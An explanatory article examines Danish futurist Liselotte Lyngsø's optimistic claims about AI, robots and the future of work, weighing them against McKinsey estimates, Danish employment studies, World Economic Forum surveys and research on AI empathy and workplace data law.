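# Liselotte Lyngsø on AI, robots and the future of work

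## Who Liselotte Lyngsø is and the Danish debate on automation

Liselotte Lyngsø is a Danish futurist who studies trends and describes possible futures, mostly for paying clients. She founded the consultancy Future Navigator in 2003, hosts the podcast Supertrends, and comments on work and technology in the media and on stage. She is broadly hopeful about work, arguing that machines will take over many tasks but that new work will appear. Denmark had a national debate about automation in the late 2010s, when the government set up a council on technological change and the consulting firm McKinsey estimated how much of the country's working time machines could take over.

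### Career and trade

Lyngsø holds a Master of Philosophy in economics and politics from Oxford. She attended St Antony's College there, according to *Liselotte Lyngsø*, a speaker profile on fellow futurist Gerd Leonhard's website. She then worked in the Forward Studies Unit, the European Commission's in-house office for long-range thinking, and as director of research at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, a think tank. She also worked in IKEA's scenario unit in Malmö and ran Fahrenheit 212, an innovation consultancy under the advertising company Saatchi. Her biographies give no years for these posts and differ slightly on the job titles. She has also lectured on innovation at Copenhagen Business School, according to Transition World.

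She sits on the boards of the car rental company SIXT, Copenhagen Business Academy and the Folkemøde, a yearly democracy festival on the island of Bornholm. Her advisory posts include the government's expert council on public mobility, the Council for an Age-Friendly Denmark and a panel on the future of mobility at FDM, the Danish motorists' association. She co-wrote a study of cyber threats towards 2030 for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Liselotte Lyngsø, M.Phil* lists her as a member of its advisory board. Most of her public advisory work concerns transport, ageing and security, and she speaks on employment as a generalist with a degree in economics and no post in labour-market research.

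A futurist like Lyngsø begins her work with trend spotting, which means collecting early signs of change, such as a new habit among teenagers or a new machine in a warehouse, and asking where they might lead. In Future Navigator's exercise *Looking to the future*, people at a client institute each contributed a "trendcard" to a shared picture of what would shape the institute. The results feed into workshops, scenarios and keynote talks. *What Does a Futurist Do* (Inteligencia, 2026) describes the role as exploring possible futures and distinguishes it from forecasting.

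The difference between a forecast and a scenario matters to anyone who wants to check a futurist's claims. A proper forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that driverless trucks will carry freight on Danish motorways by 2030. Anyone can check in 2030 whether that happened. With enough such forecasts, they can also check the forecaster, because about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance should have happened. A scenario is a coherent story about one of several possible futures. A haulage company might write one scenario in which driverless trucks come early and another in which regulators keep them off the road, then ask whether its plans would survive both. Neither scenario has a probability attached, so nobody can call the author wrong when only one of them happens.

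Future Navigator sells scenario workshops, but its *Purpose of the Futurist Master class* states that the aim is to "learn how to predict the future" and to teach others to do it. Readers of Lyngsø's statements about work therefore have to decide each time whether she is predicting something or inviting an audience to imagine it.

She also sells talks and courses on the subjects she comments on. Future Navigator's *Book us* offers presentations, moderation and longer projects that train a client's staff as futurists. One of her two advertised keynotes is about superintelligence. In the other, about the employees of the future, she warns that companies risk ending up "empty-handed" if they ignore new feedback methods and "re-humanization" (using technology to free people for what she regards as distinctively human). Future Navigator's *The 30 Day Crash Course* lists undated prices of €75 for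 a month online, €1,100 plus expenses for a two-day workshop and €12,000 plus expenses for a private day.

In *Future Navigator*, Jessing and Holm-Pedersen (2016), two master's students at Aalborg University, interviewed a leader, a director and an employee of the firm. They described a company that earns its money from knowledge about the future and views that future optimistically, as a set of possibilities people only have to seize. Its staff said they had no ideology and could adopt whatever perspective suited the client and the direction the client wanted to take. Three interviews are thin evidence, and the students called their result a snapshot that would have looked different under another theory. Still, their description fits the firm's commercial position, since a speaker who sells readiness for change does well when change looks large and the audience looks able to master it. This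 does not make Lyngsø's claims false, but it is a reason to look for support outside her own company. McKinsey deserves the same caution because it advises companies on new technology.

### Tasks, jobs and generative AI

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine or a program. A job usually consists of several tasks. A sales assistant in a Danish supermarket, for example, unloads goods, fills shelves, takes payment and helps customers. A self-checkout till removes much of the payment task but leaves the others. *Automatiseringens effekter på det danske arbejdsmarked* (2017), McKinsey's summary for the government, estimated that machines could take over about half the working hours in retail and wholesale, and that sales assistants might spend up to 70 percent of their time with customers. It added that the sector might employ fewer Danes, so a job can survive automation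 even as fewer people hold it.

Generative AI, widely used at work since late 2022, produces text, images, code or speech on request. In the same supermarket, it could draft replies to complaints or write the text for next week's offers, which a self-checkout till cannot do.

When a job does disappear, the workers sometimes move into another. *A Future That Works* (2017), which McKinsey wrote with a research centre at Aarhus University, gives the example of Danish banks. Between 1994 and 2014 they shed 11,000 tellers and added 9,000 advisers, and often the same employees made the switch. The example is reassuring, but the two groups together still lost 2,000 jobs.

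### The Disruption Council

The Danish government set up the Disruption Council in 2017, chaired by Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen. The government's pamphlet *Forlæns ind i fremtiden* ("Forwards into the future") explained the imported word "disruption" as a new wave of change. Around the time of the council's first meeting, the prime minister visited the supermarket group Coop with Lizette Risgaard, a council member and the country's most senior union leader, and talked about retraining. Nordic Labour Journal's *Disruption shakes the Nordic agreement model* reports that Risgaard had written several times that she did not fear technological mass unemployment. She was worried about the Danish labour-market model, in which unions and employers settle pay and conditions between themselves.

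The membership list of the council, Disruptionrådet in Danish, has 29 people besides the ministers. They include the heads of LEGO and Maersk, union presidents, a shop steward, a film director, and the technology chief of the robot maker Universal Robots. Lyngsø is not among them, although a digital trend analyst, Christiane Vejlø, is. Philipp Schröder, an Aarhus economist, also had a seat. He co-wrote the first report on Denmark by McKinsey, the council's main source of numbers.

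The council met eight times and agreed on two ambitions, that Denmark should stay among the richest countries and that nobody should fall behind, with 15 objectives under them. The Danish Government's final report, *Prepared for the future of work* (2019), concluded that "more robots will not mean fewer people in the labour market". Ministers expected robots to change job descriptions more than cause unemployment. The government's 2017 agreement with unions and employers included DKK 400 million for workers who wanted further education or a new trade.

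Danish ministers shared Lyngsø's expectation that new work will appear, and the head of the country's largest union confederation nearly agreed.

### McKinsey's figures

For its first Danish report, published in April 2017, McKinsey divided the workforce into about 400 occupations, broke those into more than 2,000 tasks and estimated how long each task takes. It then listed which of 18 human capabilities each task requires, including fine motor skills, logical reasoning and reading other people's emotions, and judged how far existing technology could match each capability. From this it calculated the share of working time that could be automated in each occupation, then weighted the occupations by size to get a national figure.

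In an invented example, a shop assistant spends 40 percent of the week filling shelves and 60 percent with customers. If machines could do 80 percent of the shelf work and 10 percent of the customer work, the automatable share of the job would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38 percent.

McKinsey estimated that 40 percent of working hours in Denmark could be automated, equal to the labour of a million full-time workers. The global average was 49 percent, and McKinsey attributed the difference mainly to the mix of sectors, including Denmark's large public sector. The potential was up to 73 percent for machine operators and 19 percent for professionals such as teachers. It averaged 52 percent in the occupations of people with only primary school and 24 percent in those of people with long higher education. People with lower-middle incomes were the most exposed.

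The 40 percent estimate was for working hours, and only 5 percent of jobs consisted of more than 80 percent automatable tasks. Other estimates for the Danish labour market from the period varied widely depending on what was measured. The think tanks Kraka and CEVEA and the union HK put 34 to 38 percent of jobs at high risk; several studies of that kind used a method from Oxford that gives each occupation as a whole a probability of automation. OECD studies cited by the Danish Government put 7 to 10 percent of employed people at high risk of significant changes.

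In a factsheet, *McKinsey-rapport* (2017), the Danish employment ministry (Beskæftigelsesministeriet) pointed out that McKinsey's data on what people do in each occupation came only from the American labour market of 2011 to 2014, because no such data existed for Denmark. The method therefore assumes that Danish nurses, for example, do the same work as American nurses, which is a weakness. The ministry also noted that McKinsey had not published a detailed description of its growth model or of how accurate it was. That model produced the estimate that automation could add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to yearly growth. The estimate assumes that displaced workers return to work at average productivity, so it cannot be used as proof that they will find new jobs.

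In December 2017 McKinsey delivered a second analysis, this time for the council. It kept the 40 percent figure and added a measure of how easily people move between types of job. McKinsey used this to identify 250,000 to 300,000 workers whose tasks were more than 60 percent automatable and who would usually move to other automatable jobs. This was the number that worried politicians most. Bus and truck drivers, machine operators and warehouse workers made up much of the group. McKinsey also estimated that developing and introducing the technology could create 90,000 to 150,000 jobs by 2030.

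Nordic Labour Journal's *Teaching Danes how to manage robots*, which covered the council's December meeting, gave both of McKinsey's estimates and said that new jobs would emerge, "but fewer and in different sectors". McKinsey had not concluded that there would be fewer jobs. Its estimate of 90,000 to 150,000 new jobs left out those that arise when firms sell more or when richer customers spend more, and it expected total employment to hold up, as it had in the past. The 250,000 to 300,000 were the people who would find it hardest to move to other work, and not all of them were certain to lose their jobs.

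The dates were also confused. McKinsey's 40 percent was the share of Danish working hours that technology could already automate in 2017. The year 2055 came from a separate global model, in which half of the world's work activities might be automated by then, give or take 20 years. By 2019 the Danish Government had combined the two figures, writing of 40 percent of Danish hours "up to the year 2055". Automation was much faster in McKinsey's middle scenario for the council, reaching up to 80 percent of the potential by 2035, or about a third of all working hours.

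That scenario assumed, in a footnote, that no AI better than humans in every cognitive field would exist by 2035. McKinsey also rated creativity and social skills among the capabilities hardest to automate, five years before generative AI reached ordinary offices. The figures are best read as well-informed expectations from 2017.

The Danish debate has changed since then. In *Kun en bred indsats kan sikre produktivitetsgevinster fra AI*, Koch and Kjeldsen cite official statistics showing that the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2025. The union confederation FH published its AI panel's recommendations in *Lønmodtagernes blik på AI og betydningen for fremtidens arbejdsliv* (2025). A month later, Uniavisen's *Study* (2026) reported research in which young job seekers were the hardest hit. The council had worried about drivers and warehouse workers,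 but hardly about young job seekers.

### The record of Lyngsø's views

Lyngsø has commented on work throughout these years, but much of what she said survives only in summaries on Future Navigator's blog. Many of these summaries are undated, and the kind of source matters as much as the date when judging her comments.

Lyngsø's own writing is the safest source for her views. She wrote *10 lessons for the future that you will learn during Covid-19* under her own name early in the pandemic, which she saw as an involuntary laboratory for new ways of working. Direct quotations are the next safest source. Future Navigator's *The future of X #2*, a summary of a podcast by the American media company OZY, quotes her as saying that gamers who become pilots have "basically already done the training". The summary also covers four other guests, so a careless reader could easily credit her with something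 one of them said.

The few reports by outsiders are friendly. Sylwester (2022) wrote up a podcast interview that February in *Looking into the Future of Work, Relationships and the Metaverse*. Future Navigator reposted the text on its own blog, where it may look like a second source. That October, Lyngsø spoke to the British Chamber of Commerce for Luxembourg. The account in the Luxembourg magazine Delano (2022) came from Keith Amoss of the chamber, which had hosted her.

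Future Navigator's paraphrases of Lyngsø need the most care. Its *What will our work life look like in the year 2100?* summarises an interview with the radio programme The Naked Scientists. It opens with the claim that machines will keep taking over jobs and that "There's no way to stop it", before introducing Lyngsø. She may well agree, but the sentence is the company's. Her views on AI assistants also come largely through Future Navigator. Its *The Future of Work with AI* mostly paraphrases her, and its *AI* is less direct still, because it summarises a report by the technology company TCS that consulted her along with other experts.

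## Why Lyngsø expects work to remain when machines take over tasks

Lyngsø made her case in interviews with the American business magazine Fast Company in 2018, the radio programme The Naked Scientists, and OZY's podcast about the workplace. The podcast's listing, The Future of X (2019), dates the season's first episode to 18 November 2019. The radio interview is harder to date, but Future Navigator recommends the Fast Company article in its summary of the interview, so the summary was written in 2018 or later.

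Lyngsø expects robots to eventually work more cheaply and efficiently than people, according to Jared Lindzon's Fast Company article, which Samsung Insights reprinted in full as *This Is What Work Will Look Like in 2100*. She thinks most people will then turn to problems that a computer cannot solve. "The machines will become very good at being machines in the years ahead," she told Lindzon, and people will have to be very good at being human.

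In the radio interview, Lyngsø explains why people should still have work to do. As Future Navigator paraphrases her, people get busier the more technology they introduce, and a world of around 10 billion people will have plenty of needs. The new jobs will also require qualities that robots lack, such as empathy. Her conclusion depends heavily on that last claim, because if robots could do the new jobs too, employers would have the same reason as before to choose the cheaper machine.

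Lyngsø was talking about the 2030s and 2100, and she told Lindzon that the change would take at least a generation. She gave no employment rate or number of jobs to check along the way, but current evidence can still show whether the process she describes is happening.

### Monitoring elderly people

Her main example is elderly care. Care providers now monitor old people to know exactly when they need water or exercise. According to Future Navigator's summary, this has created a "hydra's head" of extra jobs, a reference to the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads whenever someone cut one off.

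Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the staff of a nursing home spend 10 hours a week walking from room to room to check on residents. The home installs sensors and stops the rounds, which saves those 10 hours. But the sensors raise 60 alerts a week, and each takes a care worker 15 minutes, or 15 hours in total. The home now needs 5 more hours of work a week than before, as Lyngsø would expect.

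If the home then buys software that settles 80 percent of the alerts without help, perhaps by recognising false alarms, the remaining twelve take 3 hours. That is 7 hours less work than the old rounds required.

The residents and the sensors are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the share of the new tasks that still needs a person. If the software settles 20 of the 60 alerts, the other 40 take the same 10 hours that the rounds used to take. If it settles more, the technology reduces the amount of work.

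Lyngsø could reply that cheap monitoring leads to more monitoring. If the home also started tracking sleep, falls and medicine, and alerts rose from 60 to 300, the same software would still leave 60 for the staff, and the 5 extra hours would return. Her example therefore holds only if new tasks multiply faster than machines learn to handle them, and if someone pays for the extra hours, which in Danish elderly care mostly means the municipalities.

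Monitoring machines does not always create more work than the machines save. In Wittrock (2025), *Are robots stealing our jobs?*, Alf Rehn of the University of Southern Denmark describes the driverless Copenhagen metro, where far fewer people watch over the trains than before. Care is different because many alerts require physical help. Software may detect that a resident is thirsty, but it cannot bring a glass of water. Norbert Krüger, a robotics professor at the same university, told Wittrock that fine motor skills remain one of the two main difficulties in robotics. He also fears that elderly care could become "industrialized" and inhumane unless society decides against it. If society does decide against it, some care work may survive because people want a human to do it, even where a machine could.

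Fewer hours of care work need not mean fewer care workers either. *AI løser ikke arbejdskraftkrisen* (2026), a short analysis by the Danish think tank Mandag Morgen, argues that AI will not provide more nurses or stop the population from ageing, though it can change how much of the work people have to do. A nursing home with unfilled posts could save 7 hours a week without dismissing anyone.

### The farming comparison

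Future Navigator's *The future of X #1*, the company's summary of the OZY podcast, adds a historical argument. According to the summary, almost 100 percent of jobs were on farms less than a century ago, machines now do the farm work, and the farmers "are still not unemployed". This argument is in the company's words. The summary also covers two other guests and quotes Lyngsø directly only once, on creativity.

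The figure is wrong for Denmark. A century before the podcast, the country already had railways, shipyards and a capital with more than half a million inhabitants. In *Robotter på det danske arbejdsmarked* (2023), the economy ministry (Økonomiministeriet) says that farming was mechanised over both the 19th and 20th centuries, and that a large part of the farm workforce found jobs in the towns during that time.

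The corrected history still supports Lyngsø, since much farm work disappeared without causing permanent mass unemployment. But the change took generations. The ministry points out that much of this kind of adjustment can happen as older workers retire and young people enter the new occupations. A farmhand could stay on the farm until retirement while his children took factory jobs. If machines took over a similar share of work within 15 years, workers themselves would have to change trades mid-career.

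The ministry describes several effects of automation, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. When a machine replaces workers in one function, demand for their labour falls. The machine also makes production cheaper, so people become richer and buy more, and firms invest more. This extra spending and investment raises demand for labour in functions that have not been automated. New job functions also appear in which robots are not more productive than people. Economists call this the reinstatement effect, and the ministry uses farming as its historical example.

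By definition, the reinstatement effect covers only new work that people do at least as well as machines. It was safe to assume that farm machinery would leave such work for people, because a threshing machine could not do a farmhand's new job in a bank or a dairy. The assumption is less safe for software that can learn new tasks. History is good evidence that people keep finding new things to want, but it is much weaker evidence that other people will provide them.

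Pay matters as well as the number of jobs. Suppose a machine can handle an alert for 40 kroner. An employer who cares only about cost will not pay a person more than 40 kroner to do it equally well. People could then have work but earn too little to live on, and a high employment rate would not show this.

### Industrial robots in Denmark

The ministry's analysis is the best Danish evidence on how earlier machines affected employment. Danish companies had about 600 industrial robots in the early 1990s and just over 7,000 by 2023. The ministry compared 45 commuting areas from 1996 to 2019 to see whether employment grew more slowly where manufacturers installed more robots. Manufacturers might buy robots because their area is booming, so the ministry used only the differences between industries that trends abroad could explain.

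The study found no sign that robots had reduced employment, either in manufacturing or overall. Outside manufacturing, one extra robot per 1,000 employed people, roughly the gap between the most and least robot-intensive quarters of the areas, raised employment growth by almost 6 percentage points over the period. Total growth was about 16 percent. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 11 points, and the gain was too weak to show up as a rise in total employment.

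Comparing areas gives a better answer than comparing firms. The Danish Economic Councils, an independent advisory body, found that manufacturers who automated employed about 8 percent more people three years later, but the ministry concluded that the extra jobs had come mainly from other manufacturers.

The ministry also followed individual workers aged 22 to 42 who worked in manufacturing in 2000 and had been at their workplace for at least two years. This comes closest to testing Lyngsø's claim that people move on to something else. Over the next two decades, the average increase in robots led these workers to spend about 27 more weeks with a new employer and in a new job function. Their total time in work and the growth of their hourly pay hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the study left out workers over 42, who may have found it hardest to start again.

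Studies using similar methods found that robots did not reduce employment in Germany but lowered both employment and pay in the United States between 1990 and 2014. Most of the Americans affected became unemployed or left the workforce instead of moving to another area. The ministry considers Denmark well prepared because its labour market combines easy hiring and firing with retraining and a safety net. Lyngsø's general rule may therefore partly reflect Danish institutions.

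### AI and employment since 2022

Industrial robots do a narrow set of physical tasks, so studies of generative AI test her expectation more directly. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish employment records. They surveyed 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. The 2024 round covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

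Their updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), compares people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the technology arrived. If both groups' earnings rose by 5 percent, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. The estimates for earnings and working hours were all close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also showed no unusual change in employment.

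The surveys give Lyngsø some direct support. About 8 percent of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the technology had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 17 percent of those whose employers did promote it. The new tasks included checking what the chatbot had written and drawing up rules for its use, though later software may be able to do some of the checking. Of the users who saved time with chatbots, 85 percent spent some of it on other work tasks.

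The employment records in that study end in December 2024, and newer Danish figures look less reassuring. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from the Danish central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. They compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend, then compared adopters with firms that had not adopted AI. Employment at adopters had fallen 6 percent behind after two years and 11 percent behind by late 2025.

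The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees. They hired fewer people instead of laying anyone off, especially in occupations exposed to AI (25 percent below trend, against 7 percent in other occupations). Adoption did not affect wages. The shrinking firms employed too few people for the effect to show up in employment across the economy. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

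The two Danish studies conflict less than they seem to. The central bank's data run almost a year longer and cover firms that reported using any kind of AI, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbots in selected occupations. Some firms may also have adopted AI because they already planned to hire less, which would make its effect look larger than it was.

The central bank's result still fits poorly with Lyngsø's account. She describes machines freeing people who then move to other work, but these firms freed nobody. Instead, job seekers lost out because they found fewer vacancies.

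The evidence from Australia is similarly mixed. Its employment department, DEWR, found that employment grew even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to generative AI, by 5.6 percent between November 2022 and February 2026, but it grew by 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. The department does not regard this as definitive evidence that AI destroyed jobs, partly because the result depends on how it builds the model.

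### What employers and researchers expect

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies for *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), and they largely share Lyngsø's optimism. They expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million lost ones by 2032, a net gain of 89 million, or 6 percent of today's employment.

Very little of that gain comes from AI. Employers expect it to be the largest source of both new and lost jobs, but the two almost cancel out, leaving 0.4 million extra jobs worldwide. Growing working-age populations add 11.2 million, the largest net effect of any trend in the report. That fits Lyngsø's remark about 10 billion people better than her claim that technology itself makes everyone busier. But a larger working-age population also means more people looking for jobs, so 89 million extra jobs would not necessarily reduce unemployment. These figures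 are also employers' expectations, which may overstate or understate AI's effect.

Bent Greve, a labour-market researcher at Roskilde University (RUC), is much less hopeful than Lyngsø. In RUC's *Half of today's jobs will disappear in a few years*, an undated interview about his book *Technology and the Future of Work*, he expects half of today's job functions to be gone in 10 to 15 years. The headline overstates his forecast, since he adds that this does not necessarily mean half as many jobs. He and Lyngsø both expect many people to have to find a different kind of work, but they disagree about whether that work will exist. Greve warns that some of the people whose tasks disappear may not find other work.

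Greve expects the least educated to suffer most, even when automation first affects jobs that require more education. A graduate who loses a professional job can take one that requires less education, displacing the person who would otherwise have had it. Total employment could look healthy for a while even as some people gradually left the labour market permanently. He proposes sharing the work by gradually shortening working hours over 15 to 20 years.

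Researchers at CAISA, a Danish research centre for AI in society, have warned against confident forecasts of this kind. As Morsing (2026) reports in *Vi ved ikke, hvor mange job AI vil koste*, they object when people read figures for the tasks AI can do as predictions of lost jobs, since nobody knows what the future labour market will look like. This is a reason not to treat Greve's half as a forecast of unemployment, and it also makes Lyngsø's promise of jobs that nobody has discovered yet uncertain.

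The World Economic Forum's figures also give some support to Greve's worry about people who cannot make the move. Of the roles most similar to a declining one, 44 percent are expected to decline as well. About six in ten routes from a declining role to a growing one lead into a different family of jobs. Employers think 14 percent of workers will need training by 2032 but are unlikely to get it.

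## The skills, workplaces and education Lyngsø recommends

Like many futurists, Lyngsø recommends empathy and curiosity to people who have to change jobs, but she adds irritation and laziness. According to Future Navigator, she described creativity on the OZY podcast as being lazy, irritated and curious, or "all the stuff that machines are not".

### What machines are supposed to lack

People notice problems worth solving when they are irritated, and laziness makes them want to solve those problems with less effort. Future Navigator gives the example of the robot vacuum cleaner, which exists because people did not want to clean the floor themselves. Lyngsø applies the same idea to payments in an interview with the Danish outlet Erhverv+, which Future Navigator summarises. "Laziness is the way forward," she says, because shoppers who can pay by smiling at a camera soon forget they ever needed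 a card and a code.

Curiosity leads people to things they would not have looked for. Lyngsø told the Danish magazine FORA that society is in a "feedback crisis", in which a search engine finds only what people search for and the people who could tell them something else have gone silent. In a speech covered in Future Navigator's *International women's day 2020*, she stressed the importance of feedback from people we cannot stand. She also says her son secretly spent €4,000 on PlayStation games over three years. She rented out his room to cover the cost, but she also told herself "Interesting. Exciting!" and began exploring the game Fortnite to understand why virtual things were becoming so valuable.

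Empathy is useful when a problem has a cause that people are reluctant to mention. A sensor in a nursing home may show that a resident drinks too little. A care worker may realise that the resident avoids water because she is embarrassed to ask for help getting to the toilet.

In Future Navigator's summary of the Naked Scientists interview, Lyngsø says only that empathy will be "difficult" for machines to master. The company itself goes further and says that robots cannot offer it. The remark in the OZY summary about emotional skills that no robot can master comes from the company's account of another guest, James Canton of the Institute for Global Futures.

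Lyngsø argues both that machines cannot do these things and that people will want a human to do them. Either reason alone could keep people in work. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but audiences still follow human players.

### Empathy and creativity in machines

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, distinguish recognising what someone feels (cognitive empathy) from sharing the feeling (emotional empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy). They showed people advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, half of it written by humans and half by OpenAI's GPT-4. Regardless of who had really written it, they told some readers that the author was a human, told others that it was an AI, and told a third group nothing.

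The 641 readers in the first experiment rated the AI's advice higher than the human advice on cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92). The human texts scored slightly higher on emotional empathy, but the difference was not statistically significant. What readers were told about who wrote the text made no significant difference to any rating. A second experiment with 500 people produced the same general pattern.

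*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports similar ratings. Human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, while replies from three AI models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The word "templatic" in the title points to a weakness, since replies that follow a template may please a reader at first but sound hollow with repetition.

These results count against the claim that machines cannot offer empathy, at least in writing. They do not show that the models feel anything, but an employer who wants comforting replies to customers pays for the effect on the customer. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the studies probably understate what current AI can do. But Festor and colleagues asked people to judge short texts about an imagined situation, and picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. A care worker has to notice distress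 in someone who has not written anything, and respond to it.

Lyngsø's 2018 expectation that computers would leave creative work to people is harder to defend. Open problems in mathematics once looked like a good example of such work, but OpenAI has since released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems thought to be intractable. It is hard to dismiss as a recombination of known steps. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

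Mathematics does have an advantage that most workplaces lack, because a computer program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a new rota will make a nursing home a better place to live. People also posed the Unique Games Conjecture before an AI proved it, so Lyngsø's idea that humans find the problems may still hold.

Even so, finding a problem does not always require irritation. A hospital secretary who has to type the same patient number into three systems might get annoyed and ask for one login, but software that analyses how staff use the systems could find the same repetition. The software cannot easily work out which inefficiencies people mind. People will still have to supply that knowledge, but they may do so as customers who complain for free, so it need not provide anyone with a job.

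### Whether people will prefer a human

The claim that people will prefer a human has better support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. They then assigned the partner at random, so many participants did not get the one they had chosen, and each pair texted for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI.

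Before the conversations, participants expected a human to offer more emotional support than a machine but also to judge them more. They expected equally good advice from both. This is a problem for Lyngsø, who thinks people need uncomfortable feedback from others, because some people may choose a machine to avoid it.

The preference for humans may also weaken. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had first wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans when the conversations became personal. But the human partners in the shorter experiments were other participants, and people may be more reluctant to replace a friend or a trusted nurse than a stranger.

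A preference for humans creates work only if someone pays for it. If 100 elderly people would all rather have a visit from a person than talk to a chatbot, but the municipality can afford only 30 visits, the other 70 get the chatbot. Private customers can decide for themselves whether to pay for human work. Lyngsø's list of trends for 2025 included a revival of ceramics and knitting, and anyone who buys a handmade bowl when a factory sells a cheaper one is paying partly because a person made it. But that market would have to grow enormously to employ many of the people whose tasks machines take over.

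### What employers ask for

Employers want several of the abilities on Lyngsø's list. In the World Economic Forum's latest survey, seven of the ten most important skills for 2027 are non-technical, including creativity and curiosity. The top two skills overall are AI literacy and the ability to apply AI, automation and data. Employers also expect the use of AI literacy to grow fastest by 2032.

The Forum's publications are inconsistent about empathy. SkillReporter's *The Core Skills for 2030*, which summarises the Forum's 2025 survey, lists empathy and active listening among the steady skills that employers do not expect to become much more important. heise online's *Job Market Requirements 2030* covers an older white paper in which the Forum expects creativity, critical thinking and empathy to rank ahead of AI skills by 2030.

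None of this shows that machines lack these abilities. Employers may want curious staff because curious people learn to use AI faster. Employers also expect some kinds of digital and creative work to decline, so creativity may not protect people who do routine creative work.

### Teams, breaks and flexible hours

Lyngsø wants to redesign workplaces so that these abilities are useful. In the Fast Company interview reprinted by Samsung Insights, she recommends teams of at most eight or ten people, "enough to share two pizzas", because she considers that size best for innovation. She offers no evidence for the number, but smaller teams do have fewer pairs of people who may need to coordinate. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight people form 28, ten form 45, and an office of 50 forms 1,225.

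Lyngsø expects AI tools to help choose each team's size and members by matching personalities and skills. Employers would then recruit whole teams that work well together, which she calls team hunting. Such a team might move between companies "almost like a marching band", negotiate its own insurance and healthcare, and live close together. This would conflict with the Danish labour-market model.

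Team hunting would benefit people who already have a good team. A new graduate without one could find it harder to get hired, especially if employers stopped advertising jobs for individuals. Team hunting also fits poorly with Lyngsø's advice about feedback, since a team that stays together for ten years because its members get on well may rarely hear from anyone they cannot stand.

Lyngsø would replace retirement with several breaks during working life, when people rest, reconsider and retrain. Someone who would otherwise work from 25 to 67 would have to continue until 71 to take four one-year breaks and still do the same amount of work. An economist with a desk job might welcome the exchange, but a bricklayer with a bad back might not be able to work at 71 and would lose part of a retirement he could otherwise have counted on. She does not explain who would pay people during the breaks.

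She also expects fixed working hours to disappear and people to combine part-time and contract work. In Future Navigator's *How to gain*, an undated summary of an article in the Danish business newspaper Børsen, she compares working life to LEGO bricks that people rearrange over time, often working for several companies at once. She argues that depending on one company is becoming riskier because companies' lifespans are getting shorter. Working for several employers spreads that risk, but someone with three small contracts may have three sets of deadlines and nobody responsible for their total workload.

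Lyngsø has pointed out the main limit to flexible hours, which is that some jobs require people to be present at a given time. In 2022 she said on the podcast that Sylwester wrote up that society was dividing into "time owners", who decide when and where they work, and "time slaves", such as hospital staff, who cannot. Employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expect the largest job gains among farm workers, construction workers, nurses, and people who serve food and drink. Most of these workers cannot work from home or choose their own hours, so Lyngsø's design is a poor fit for many of the growing jobs.

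The forecasts of a shorter working week in the Fast Company article come from Yesim Kunter, a futurist in London who works with the toy industry. Kunter predicted a fall from 37.5 hours to 36 by 2030 and to 30 by 2100. Lyngsø expected women's share of the workforce to rise from 46 percent to half in the 2030s, but added that a futurist also has to consider the opposite scenario.

### Precision leadership

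Lyngsø believes that the information society is giving way to a "precision society", in which detailed data lets companies and public services tailor what they do to each individual. Precision leadership applies this to the workplace. According to Future Navigator's summary of the Børsen article, managers will use data on employees' mental and physical health, what they like to eat, when they work best, whether they prefer a warm or a cold office, and whom they work well with. Future employees will expect their bosses to do this, according to the summary.

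For example, an insurance company might learn that one employee concentrates best before noon and sleeps badly after evening meetings. Her manager moves the meetings, and she does better work. But the manager could also infer from the same data that she is likely to go on sick leave, and then pass her over for promotion without telling her why. She cannot easily allow the first use of her data while preventing the second.

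European law already restricts much of this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, and an employer needs a specific legal ground to use it. Explicit consent can be one, but only if the employee gives it freely, which is doubtful when the person asking also decides her pay. The Danish Data Protection Act lets employers rely on consent under the same conditions. Denmark's act on health information in the labour market further limits employers, who may generally ask about an illness only if it would significantly affect the person's ability to do the job. A Danish manager may ask who wants a cooler room, but would struggle to justify routinely collecting everyone's mental-health data.

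Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes software that assigns tasks based on personal traits as high-risk, a category that probably includes tools that form teams by personality. The requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, take effect later than the ban.

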